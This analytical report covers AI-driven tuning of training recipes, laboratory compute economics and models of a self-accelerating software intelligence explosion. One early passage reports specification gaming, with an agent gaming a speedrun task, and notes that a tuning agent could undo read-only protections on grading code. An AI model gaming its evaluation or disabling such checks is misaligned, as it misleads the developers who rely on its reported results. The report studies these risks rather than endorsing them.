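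A recipe can also fit the validation data too closely. Li reports a rank correlation of 0.71 between validation and test scores. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, about one in four pairs of recipes would swap order on the test data. Ferreira and colleagues used the same validation score to guide the search and to judge the result, so their comparison cannot show whether any method overfitted.

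Agents can overfit in ways that classical optimisers cannot, because they can read the benchmark questions. In the Hugging Face experiment, the agent examined all 2,114 questions in one part of a benchmark meant to test visual perception. It found that 83.5% were about recognising people, places, artworks or text, and then designed a mixture with much less data on ordinary objects and general questions about images. This is a sensible way to raise the score, but it may produce a model that is worse at describing an ordinary photograph. All ten benchmarks guided the search, so none was held out to check for this.

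Hugging Face removed training examples whose images closely resembled benchmark images, but did not check for matching text. More than half of the ScienceQA questions have no image, so image matching could not detect copies of them.

An agent may also raise its score by breaking the intent of the task, which researchers call specification gaming. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* tested three recent models on training an image classifier to 94% accuracy as fast as possible. Claude Fable 5 was the best at the task and the most prone to gaming it, which suggests that stronger agents need stricter checks.

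One precaution is to stop the agent from changing the score. Hugging Face made 39 files read-only, including the training and grading code, and compared them with a stored fingerprint before every launch. The agent could make the files writable again, so the protection depended on the fingerprint check. In *AlphaLab* (2026), agents build their own evaluation and look for faults in it before they start tuning. That might catch an error like the ScienceQA fault earlier, but it also gives the agents control over how their success is measured.

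These precautions do not remove the effects of luck or of tuning to known benchmarks. To remove them, a developer needs to retrain the winning recipe with new seeds and test it on data not used in the search. At 304 GPU-hours per run, retraining the winner and the baseline with three new seeds each would have taken Hugging Face about 1,800 GPU-hours, a sixth of the agent's budget.

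## How much a faster search saves a laboratory

The table lists the main search speedups (marked "Search") and compute-efficiency gains (marked "Training"). In live tests, researchers trained new models during the search. In replayed tests, they looked up the scores of finished runs, and in simulated tests, they used a fitted model's predictions.

| Study or method | What was tuned | Baseline | Runs | Result |
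| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yen and colleagues | Pretraining mixture | Hyperband; random search | Simulated | Search 2.6×; 3.3× |
| Chen and colleagues, ADMIRE-BayesOpt | Fine-tuning mixture | Randomly chosen trials | Replayed | Search 4.4× |
| Mao and Du | Pretraining mixture | Random batch | Simulated | Search 1.3× |
| Chen and colleagues, Olmix | Mixture after data changes | Full new search | Live | Search 3.8× |
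| PLES | Learning-rate law | Grid and two other methods | Live and simulated | Search over 10× |
| LLMTuna | Settings of a small model | TPE | Live | Search over 2× |
| Ferreira and colleagues, classical methods | Settings of a small model | Code-editing agent | Live | Search 4× |
| Chen and colleagues, Olmix | Pretraining mixture | Untuned mixture | Live | Training 3.05× |
| HyperP | Optimizer and learning rate | Another optimizer with muP | Live | Training 1.58× |
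| Autoresearch | Training code | Human-tuned code | Live | Training 1.12× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in the nanoGPT speedrun | Optimizer and schedules | Human baseline | Live | Training 1.02× |

Only the last two rows use human work as the baseline, and both measure the finished recipe, not the effort of finding it. Other comparisons with people give benchmark scores. In the ADMIRE-BayesOpt replays, for example, that method and a simple regression both found better mixtures than the one Tülu 3's developers had tuned by hand, while DoReMi found a worse one. None of these studies measured how much compute experts would have needed to find equally good settings, so a laboratory that tunes by hand can't work out its own speedup from the table.

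The figures for agents also omit the compute that the language model used to propose each trial, because Ferreira and colleagues counted only the time spent training models.

### From search speedup to savings

Suppose tuning takes a share s of a laboratory's research compute and becomes k times cheaper. If the laboratory divides its work as before, the same budget buys

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

times as much of it. With a share of 15% and a fivefold speedup, that is 1/(0.85 + 0.15/5) = 1.14. Even free tuning would give only 1/0.85 = 1.18, because the other 85% of the work costs as much as before. The 15% is purely illustrative, since no laboratory has published its real share. The next table shows how much the answer depends on it.

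| Share spent on tuning | 2× cheaper | 5× cheaper | 10× cheaper | Free |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 15% | 1.08 | 1.14 | 1.16 | 1.18 |
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.32 | 1.37 | 1.43 |

Doubling the speed of tuning saves a laboratory that spends 30% on tuning as much as eliminating tuning would save one that spends 15%. So the share matters at least as much as the speedup, and some of the largest speedups apply to searches that already use very little compute. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports that DoReMi used over 87 times as much search compute as its own method, ByDoRe. But DoReMi's search took only 2.1 × 10¹⁸ operations, while training the 1-billion-parameter target on 150 billion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁰, so the 87-fold reduction saves about 0.2% of the target's training compute. *FastMix*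 (2026) describes a search that takes 1.3 GPU-hours, for a target that would need about 165 GPU-hours at the speed of Hugging Face's tests, so speeding up that search further would save less than 1% of the target's training time.

The Olmix saving, as a share of the final run's compute, also depends on the size of the final model. Repeating the full search after all five data updates took 832 proxy runs, or about 4.5 × 10²⁰ operations. That is 75% of the compute needed to train a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. Reusing old ratios cuts the search to 19%. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the same saving is less than 0.1% of the training compute.

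Tuning takes a lot of compute when developers don't trust small trials. Hugging Face advises that developers can safely reject a change that hurts a small model, but should test one that helps for longer on something close to the final model. For SmolLM3, it ran trials of the full 3-billion-parameter model, each on 100 billion tokens, or about 1% of the final run. Trials of all kinds took 26% of the project's 437,760 GPU-hours. If every trial had used a fifth of the compute, the project would have used 21% less overall. But many of the trials tested architectures, and a faster search for mixtures or learning rates would not have reduced the compute those needed.

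### How laboratories divide their compute

A large company's research budget also covers work that never leads to a released model. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. The rest paid for experiments of many sizes, synthetic training data, basic research and unreleased models.

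The OpenAI figure rests on several assumptions. Epoch AI, the research group behind these estimates, started from press reports of $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was an accounting charge that spread the cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the research spending $2 billion and the total $5 billion. With three years, the total would be $6 billion, and final runs would make up 8% of it.

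The cost of the final runs is even less certain. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low ends gives $130 million, and the high ends $1.2 billion.

MiniMax's higher share depends largely on one video model, whose training cost Denain and Wu had to guess. Leaving out that model family reduces the share to about 12%, though this is too low because the family's research costs stay in the total. All the shares measure spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

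Newer figures give totals without separating experiments from final training runs. Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion of its $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026 on training, research and its own use of Claude. That is already more than the $4.1 billion it reportedly spent on training in all of 2025, according to Epoch AI. None of these sources separates tuning from other experiments.

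At the illustrative 15%, OpenAI would have spent $750 million on tuning in 2024, about a sixth of the cost of everything except the final runs. A fivefold speedup would have saved $600 million, more than the estimated cost of all the final runs. A share of 15% is possible, but so is 5%, which would reduce the saving to $200 million.

### What better settings are worth

Better tuning can also improve the final recipe, but only by as much as the current recipe falls short of the best one. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls in proportion to C^−0.154, where C is compute. This is the exponent from Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments. If a recipe leaves that part of the loss a fraction x above the best possible, perfect tuning gives a compute-efficiency gain of

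(1 + x)^(1/0.154)

When the gap x is 4%, the gain is a factor of 1.29. Halving the gap to 2% gives a gain of 13%, halving it again gives 7%, and a third halving gives 3%. Each halving gives about half the gain of the one before. It also usually takes more trials because the remaining differences are closer to the seed noise.

Olmix gained 3.05-fold over an untuned mixture, while autoresearch gained much less on code that Karpathy had already tuned carefully. Schmid reports in *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* that the 20 improvements together cut the time to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. One of them added a missing multiplier in the attention code that Karpathy had overlooked. The two projects tuned different things, so the contrast only suggests that a search gains less after careful tuning.

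In another example, from *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026), Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, reported a 19% gain after only 37 experiments on a model for company data. This may mean the starting recipe was poor, but Kahn doesn't explain what the 19% measures.

Good automated methods also tend to produce mixtures with similar scores. In the ByDoRe study, ByDoRe's mixture scored 48.50% and RegMix's scored 48.22%. A laboratory that already uses a good method should expect little improvement from switching to another.

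With final runs at 9.6% of the budget, a 1.12-fold efficiency gain that applies only to those runs saves about 1% of the total. The saving is larger if the better recipe also makes big experiments cheaper. A laboratory can instead keep its spending the same and train a better model.

#### Compared with a year of algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given performance. Ho and colleagues (2024) analysed hundreds of language models and estimated that efficiency improved 2.83-fold a year, or about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain that total by estimating the effects of individual inventions. They removed improvements from small models one at a time, trained models of several sizes, and used published estimates for changes they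 couldn't test. They could account for a 3,360-fold gain, or 2.1-fold a year.

The table converts the gains from tuning into months of progress at each rate.

| Gain | At 2.1-fold a year | At 2.83-fold a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.12, autoresearch | 1.9 months | 1.3 months |
| 1.58, HyperP | 7.4 months | 5.3 months |
| 3.05, Olmix | 18 months | 13 months |

The Olmix row overstates what a leading laboratory could gain, because its baseline was untuned. The yearly rate of progress already includes some of the benefit of tuning, since developers have always tuned their models, so these months should not be added to it.

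Separate gains also can't simply be multiplied. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they had tested, efficiency rose 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the individual gains. The gains from a better mixture and a better learning rate may overlap in the same way.

#### Where the progress came from

Most of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave less than a twofold gain. Two larger changes account for 88% of the progress they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. This switch gave an estimated 352-fold gain at 2023 compute levels. Tuning an LSTM's settings would never have produced a transformer, although an agent that can rewrite code might in principle make that kind of change.

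The second change was a correction to tuning itself. Hoffmann and colleagues replaced an early scaling law, under which models were too large for the amount of text they were trained on, with a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. Later researchers traced the early law's error to small experiments, a parameter count that left out the embedding table, and a fixed warm-up (the opening period in which the learning rate rises). Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain from the correction at 3.7-fold at 2023 compute levels. They assume that developers had followed the early law, but for many models it isn't known whether they did.

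A 3.7-fold gain is far larger than the gain autoresearch found in 700 experiments. Better tuning may therefore help most when it reveals a mistake in how a laboratory scales its settings, and much less when refining settings that are already close to the best. The scaling mistake also did more harm as models grew, so searches confined to small models could easily have missed it.

The 88% figure is itself very uncertain. The experiments used transformers with only 1.6 to 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold gain is a long extrapolation. The team also didn't test changes in training data, and the 22,000-fold estimate is 6.5 times their total. Better data selection could explain part of that gap. Most older web datasets differ in training efficiency by at most a factor of three, but one newer dataset reportedly achieved a tenfold gain.

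Tuning may also have distorted the comparison between old and new methods. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better hyperparameters, not yet discovered, could narrow the gaps they measured. For example, researchers long thought that SGD, a simple optimizer, was much worse than Adam for transformers, but later work found only a small difference with the right settings. In such cases, some of the apparent progress from a new algorithm comes from having tuned the old one badly.

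### Compute saved and days lost

Tuning takes calendar time as well as compute. SmolLM3's trials occupied 192 chips for 25 days, and its main run occupied 384 chips for 30 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the trials cost about $230,000. Running them with a fifth of the compute would have saved about $184,000. It could also have cut up to 20 days from a project that lasted roughly three months, and a small team may value that time more than the money.

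A method that needs fewer trials can still take longer. Suppose a batch of 200 random trials and a sequential search of 40 trials find equally good settings, and each trial takes one machine one day. With 200 machines, the batch finishes in one day and uses 200 machine-days. The sequential search uses 40 machine-days, but it takes 40 days because each choice depends on the previous result. If efficiency across the field improves 2.1-fold a year, a model that comes out 39 days later is about 8% behind.

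The 4.4-fold speedup reported for ADMIRE-BayesOpt measures training time added up over all the runs. The baselines picked their trials at random, so a laboratory with enough machines could run all of them at once and finish in the time of the slowest one, which could easily be sooner than ADMIRE-BayesOpt would finish.

Small batches are a reasonable compromise. If choosing ten trials at a time raised the total in the example from 40 to 50, the search would take five days and 50 machine-days. In Chew and colleagues' simulations, batches of five or ten often worked about as well as choosing one trial at a time, which suggests that the number of extra trials may be even smaller. Yen and colleagues left to future work both batches and searches that start a new trial whenever a machine becomes free. Mao and Du avoid the delay by planning all the mixtures in advance.

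Agents face the same choice. The original autoresearch runs one experiment at a time, but Karpathy told followers that the next step is for many agents to work in parallel, tuning small models and moving the best ideas to larger ones, with human contributions optional. That would use far more machines at once, and agents working separately might repeat one another's experiments.

Automation saves researchers' attention even when it saves no compute. A person who checks results once a day can make only a few sequential decisions a week, while autoresearch makes about 12 an hour. The gain in speed is smaller when a run takes 38 hours, as in Hugging Face's vision-language experiment, because the person's delay is a smaller part of the total time.

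### Which benefits recur

A faster search helps each time a laboratory has to search again, which can happen several times for a single model as its datasets change. A new architecture can also require a new learning-rate law. The savings in researchers' time recur in the same way, but the savings don't compound. A laboratory that gets 1.14 times as much work from its budget this year will also get 1.14 times as much next year, not 1.14² times as much.

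A particular fix improves efficiency only once. Every later model trained with Karpathy's corrected attention code benefits from the multiplier that had been missing, but further gains have to come from fixing other flaws, which become harder to find as the recipe improves.

Changes to the model or the data can make training less efficient, and tuning then recovers the lost efficiency. In the HyperP study, for example, the new optimizer beat the baseline on the largest model only when its settings changed with scale. A laboratory that trains a larger model each year has to repeat this tuning each time, and much of the benefit of tuning is that it preserves earlier gains.

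## Whether faster tuning can feed on itself

Better tuning produces better language models, which may in turn be better at tuning. If each round of improvement made the next one come sooner, AI progress could keep speeding up without new chips or more researchers. The usual argument for this software feedback loop concerns AI research as a whole, of which tuning is one part.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, explains the argument with an example. Suppose AI systems can do all the work of AI researchers and the amount of hardware is fixed. At first the hardware can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software. After two months the same hardware can run two AI researchers. The easiest ideas come first, so the second doubling needs three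 papers, which two researchers write in a month and a half. If every doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the last, each takes three quarters as long, and an endless series of doublings fits into eight months. If every doubling needs three times as many papers, the first three take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down.

### A model of growth

Economists describe the same contest with an equation:

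growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of software, R is research input and c is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) points out that two teams can do the same research, but the second copy of an idea is mostly worthless. With λ = 0.6, doubling research input raises the growth rate by a factor of only 1.52. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth from a given amount of research by 29%.

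While people do the research, R grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. If AI systems do it on fixed hardware, R grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so growth speeds up when λ is greater than β. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). The table shows two cases in which the first doubling takes six months.

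| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in growth rate at each doubling | × 1.07 | × 0.87 |
| Growth rate after ten doublings | × 2 | × 0.25 |
| Time for ten doublings | 3.7 years | 10.1 years |
| Length of the eleventh doubling | 3 months | 24 months |

At a steady pace, ten doublings would take five years. In the accelerating case, the equation gives infinite growth after seven and a half years, so it must stop applying before then. In the slowing case, software still improves a thousandfold in ten years, so a loop too weak to sustain itself can bring large changes.

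### Returns to software research

The ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β, is easy to measure, even though the exponents themselves are not. This ratio, called the returns to research, is roughly the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Growth speeds up when r is greater than 1, and in the two cases above r is 1.2 and 0.75. If software and research input both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research input. Researchers can therefore estimate r from the history of human research, before any AI system can do the work.

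Forethought collected estimates for several fields, most of them from Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
| --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The estimate in the last row is the roughest. It is a typical improvement of 28% a year divided by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Forethought considers image recognition the most relevant field in the table, and the estimate for that field ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. That estimate concerns the compute needed to train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers that fixed hardware can run depends on the compute needed to run a model.

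Forethought then adjusts the estimates by judgement. It raises them, perhaps by a factor of two, for techniques applied after pretraining, and perhaps by another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency measures miss. This gives a best guess of 1 to 4. It lowers that guess to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical progress happened while researchers were getting more hardware. The adjustments are as large as the differences between most of the fields, and the final range includes both acceleration and slowdown.

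*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a newer estimate, based mainly on the fall in the compute needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, combined with three estimates from training. Efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold. The ratio of their logarithms is 0.92/0.86 = 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

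Tadepalli adds a second condition. AI systems must also keep taking over tasks that only people can currently do, or those tasks will limit progress however efficient the rest becomes. The estimated returns to this automation are 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that drew the inputs from their plausible ranges, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest improvement met both conditions, compared with 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

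The calculation counts only staff as research input, so it omits the compute used in experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites growth of about 3.3-fold a year in the world's AI chips. If laboratories' experimental compute grew that fast and counted for half of research input, Tadepalli's ratio would fall from 1.07 to about 0.9. Whether the loop sustains itself therefore depends on how heavily research relies on experiments.

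### The compute bottleneck

A sweep over ten learning rates takes the same number of GPU-hours whether a student or a thousand AI researchers planned it. If the number of AI researchers grows while the number of chips stays fixed, most of the researchers may soon be waiting for results.

Economists measure this kind of limit with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs uses σ% more compute per worker. Above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and additional thinking can make up for missing experiments. Below 1, they are complements, and with fixed compute, research cannot rise above a ceiling however many researchers there are. A common formula with a constant elasticity is

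F = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where F is research input, K is compute, L is labour and γ is the weight on compute. The table shows how much F rises when compute stays fixed and the two inputs have equal weight.

| σ | 10 times the labour | A million times | Unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 24 | 32 |
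| 0.91 | 3.0 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 1,000 | No ceiling |

With ten times the labour, the rows differ by less than a factor of two. The elasticity matters much more once AI labour has grown enormously.

#### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Using 27 observations, each for one company in one year, they compared research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to compute prices. This gave σ = 2.58, so compute and labour looked like strong substitutes.

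Their other version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a laboratory can run near the size of its largest models. If those models become ten times as expensive to train, so does a test at one hundredth of their size. With this change, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding labour without adding experiments achieves nothing.

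The two versions reach different results because compute became cheaper while experiments near the frontier became more expensive. Laboratories shifted their spending from staff towards compute over the decade. In the first version, this means they spent more on an input that was getting relatively cheaper, as buyers do with substitutes. In the second, the input was getting relatively more expensive, and buyers spend more on such an input when they cannot replace it.

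Poor data weaken both results, especially the second. Whitfill and Wu relied on a single report that OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of experiments near the frontier stays constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Denain and Wu later estimated that final runs took under a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which suggests that experiments used far more compute than that ratio implies.

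The choice of version still matters a great deal for the loop. Whitfill and Wu derive the condition for runaway growth in each case:

| Elasticity | Condition for runaway growth |
| --- | --- |
| σ above 1 | λ > β |
| σ equal to 1 | (1 − γ) λ > β |
| σ below 1 | β < 0 |

When σ is below 1, growth runs away only if ideas get easier to find over time, which Whitfill and Wu think implausible. The condition in the middle row is also hard to meet. With λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 and equal weights, (1 − γ)λ is only 0.3. Each doubling of software then multiplies the growth rate by 0.87 instead of 1.07, so growth slows instead of accelerating.

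#### Can experiments become cheaper?

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that compute is a weaker bottleneck than estimates from other industries suggest. An elasticity of about 0.7, estimated from American manufacturing, would cap AI progress at roughly six times its present pace. But in the studies behind such estimates, the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by a factor of two, whereas automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones.

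Forethought's more important reply is that research needs experiments, but the compute each one needs can fall. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Researchers may also be able to learn from smaller models, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. For a decade, the compute used in the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so fewer experiments were possible near the frontier, yet algorithms kept improving.

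These replies are evidence against the version of Whitfill and Wu's model with almost no substitution, but they do not show that compute is unimportant. Total compute grew throughout that decade. If a laboratory uses more efficient training to build better models, rather than the same models with less compute, experiments near the frontier take as much compute as before. Forethought considers an elasticity between 0.83 and 1 most likely, which would leave the early stages of an acceleration largely unaffected. It gives a 10% to 40% chance that, despite the bottleneck, software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year.

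Another difficulty, which Cunningham and colleagues raise, is that some better algorithms have little value until more training compute is available. They infer this from Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the largest past improvements helped big models most. With fixed hardware, such improvements would run out even if experiments took no compute.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether small experiments predict large ones, and research on tuning provides some of the most direct evidence. The 30-million-parameter Olmix proxies ranked mixtures for 1-billion-parameter models well, which favours Forethought's view. But the best mixture can change with model size, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that learning-rate trends bend at larger scales. Small experiments can replace many large ones, but at least some checks near the final size are still needed.

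### Why a better search gives a one-time gain

A search method that needs fewer runs has the same effect as more experimental compute, so it eases the bottleneck. In the earlier example, a fivefold search speedup let a laboratory that spends 15% of its compute on tuning do 1.14 times as much work. If R rises by that factor and λ is 0.6, the growth rate rises by 8%. Ten doublings then take 3.5 years instead of 3.7 in the accelerating case, and 9.3 years instead of 10.1 in the slowing case.

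The 8% gain is permanent, but it doesn't grow. It changes the constant c but not the exponent λ − β, so progress that was slowing down continues to slow down from a slightly higher rate. Whitfill and Wu make the same point about learning from small experiments. Suppose researchers can extrapolate from runs a thousandth the size of the largest model, and so can run a thousand experiments with the compute of one full-size run. If that number stays at a thousand, the conditions for runaway growth don't change.

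Replacing random search with Bayesian optimisation based on a Gaussian process gives a laboratory a one-time gain. Given the same past results, a Gaussian process makes the same predictions whether the model under test is GPT-2 or one far more capable. When the laboratory's language models later improve, the optimiser therefore still needs about as many runs as before to search the same number of settings.

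Even a fixed optimiser could appear to be part of a feedback loop in two ways. First, more efficient training reduces the compute each trial needs, so the same amount of compute allows more trials for the Gaussian process to learn from. However, that feedback comes from the training method, and random search benefits just as much. Second, language models could write better optimisation software. The longer starting length-scales that Papenmeier and colleagues recommend are a small change to existing code, and an AI researcher might find others like it. The feedback would then come from the AI researcher, and each new version of the optimiser would be another one-time gain.

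### When the tuner improves too

With a tuning agent, the gain can grow, because a better language model may choose more informative experiments. Suppose compute is fixed and experiments are what limits tuning, so that R is the number of experiments multiplied by how much the agent learns from each. If what it learns from each grows as A^κ, the growth rate is proportional to

A^(κλ − β)

and growth speeds up only if κ is greater than β/λ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling of software would have to make the agent's experiments 1.78 times as informative. With β = 0.8, the figure is 2.52. Merely getting better with each new model is therefore not enough, because the improvement also has to outpace the growing difficulty of finding further gains.

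Agents improve with newer models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran six long searches on a version of the nanoGPT speedrun that measures training time. The logs for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 showed progress, but when their final code was run again, it was no faster than the starting code. The apparent gains were only lucky results. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. METR compared the agents with human contributors, whose labour cost very roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents were better value for at most about the first $3,000 of spending, after which people were better value.

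Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most of these searches. If they make up 80%, a language model that cost nothing to run would cut the total by only 20%, whereas halving the number of experiments would cut it by 40%. So the bottleneck already affects tuning agents, and choosing experiments well saves more than making the model cheaper to run. METR's agents had constant access to four H100 servers and probably ran more experiments than they needed, so a newer model could do better by running fewer.

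How much a better searcher can help depends on the problem. Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, observes that if results vary at random from one setting to the next, intelligence doesn't help and only the number of tests matters. If the results follow a pattern, a better searcher can use it to skip tests. The loss usually changes smoothly with the learning rate and the data mixture, but a Gaussian process already uses that smoothness. An agent's advantage has to come from information that a Gaussian process lacks, such as the meaning of the code, the limits of the hardware and experience with similar models.

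#### Jumps that run out

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent with a robot that picks apples quickly but only up to a certain height. If an agent can reach a share h of the remaining improvements and makes an effort a, it finds

h × (1 − e^(−a))

of them. With h = 0.3, one unit of effort finds 19% of the improvements, two units find 26%, and no amount finds more than 30%. Running the agent for longer is thus a poor substitute for a better agent. Each new generation of models brings a jump, followed by diminishing returns until the next.

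These jumps can become a self-sustaining loop only if they grow. Cunningham and Shetty measure an agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, so each doubling of this length must lead to more than one doubling in the next generation. They count Karpathy's autoresearch among the shallow gains. Its accepted changes included adjusted optimizer constants and new random seeds, and gains from a new seed come from luck rather than better training. Cunningham and Shetty's model leaves out the help that agents give human researchers and the new work that human discoveries open up for agents, so it may understate the agents' contribution.

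### Hybrids

In a hybrid of a language model and a classical optimiser, only the language model part improves as new language models are developed. In the growth model, the classical part raises the constant, while the language model can raise the exponent. The hybrid should therefore improve with each new language model, but so far the evidence for this is weak.

In tests by Ferreira and colleagues, Centaur did slightly worse with Opus 4.7 than with Opus 4.6, whereas agents that chose the same 14 settings without a classical optimiser did much better with Opus 4.7 than with Qwen. The classical part of Centaur probably already finds most of the gain available from those settings, so a better language model can add little. If so, a hybrid would benefit more from new models on problems where the agent can also change the code.

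The results for Brunzema and colleagues' agent, Sara, fit this explanation, since it only matched ordinary Bayesian optimisation on the disguised functions. A stronger language model's extra knowledge would probably do little to improve that result, though the model might learn to use the Gaussian process better.

### How much is left to tune

Even an agent that improves quickly is limited by how much better the recipe can get. By the earlier formula, perfectly tuning a recipe whose removable loss is 4% above the best possible would gain a factor of 1.29. This is a little over a third of one doubling, and a runaway loop needs many doublings in a row. In the accelerating case above, that gain would raise the growth rate by less than 3%.

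The savings in search compute also shrink as tuning becomes more efficient. If tuning takes 15% of a laboratory's compute and then comes to need only a tenth as much, it accounts for only 1.7% of the compute the laboratory still needs. Halving tuning compute after that would save less than 1% of the total. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates while AI improves one component, then stalls because the other components now limit it.

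Their calibration suggests roughly how strong a loop through tuning alone would have to be. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. One point on the index is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On their rough figures, the whole loop sustains itself if a one-point rise increases research effort by 15%. They put the actual increase at about 9%, based on engineers' own reports, which they consider too optimistic, though they expect the figure to rise as models improve. If AI helped only with tuning, and a 1% improvement in the part of efficiency that tuning controls raised overall efficiency by 0.15%, the requirement would be much higher. With the other assumptions unchanged, a one-point rise would have to nearly triple the effective effort that goes into tuning for the loop to sustain itself.

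New architectures, new data and larger models keep creating more to tune, so the gains need not stop for good. An agent that only adjusts settings depends on someone else to make those changes. If it also designed architectures and created training data, it could keep creating more for itself to tune. The feedback loop would then run through AI research as a whole, with tuning as one of its steps.

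Each cycle of the loop also takes time. A Gaussian process can use a new result within seconds, but a better training recipe improves the tuning agent only after a laboratory has trained a new language model with it, which can take months. Forethought suggests that laboratories could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain, for example, a two-month run could take a third as long and still have ten times as much effective compute. A 1.29-fold gain from tuning would shorten a two-month run by only about two weeks, even if laboratories used all of it for speed.

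## Measured acceleration of AI research and the forecasts built on it

OpenAI and Anthropic have released some evidence of how much their models contribute to research on their successors. Most of it covers AI research in general, but a few figures concern the steps of a training experiment, and one series tracks pretraining loss, which tuning is meant to reduce.

### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

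OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October, the company's coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The tasks were real work that researchers had given the agents, not benchmark questions.

An AI system makes these estimates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published two months earlier, describes a classifier agent that judges whether each task succeeded. The analysis sorts tasks by how long a person would have needed and leaves out those with no clear outcome. This could overstate the agents' performance if they do worst on open-ended tasks, whose success is hard to establish. The September figures included tasks in which people had intervened, and more than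 half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention.

OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which can change the average success rate even if the agents stay the same. For example, if agents succeed at 79% of one kind of task and 25% of another, the average is 52% when there are equal numbers of each, and 63% when the easier kind makes up 70% of the total. This shift could produce the whole rise from 23% to 46% only if 43% of all tasks switched from the harder kind to the easier one, so better agents probably explain at least part of the rise.

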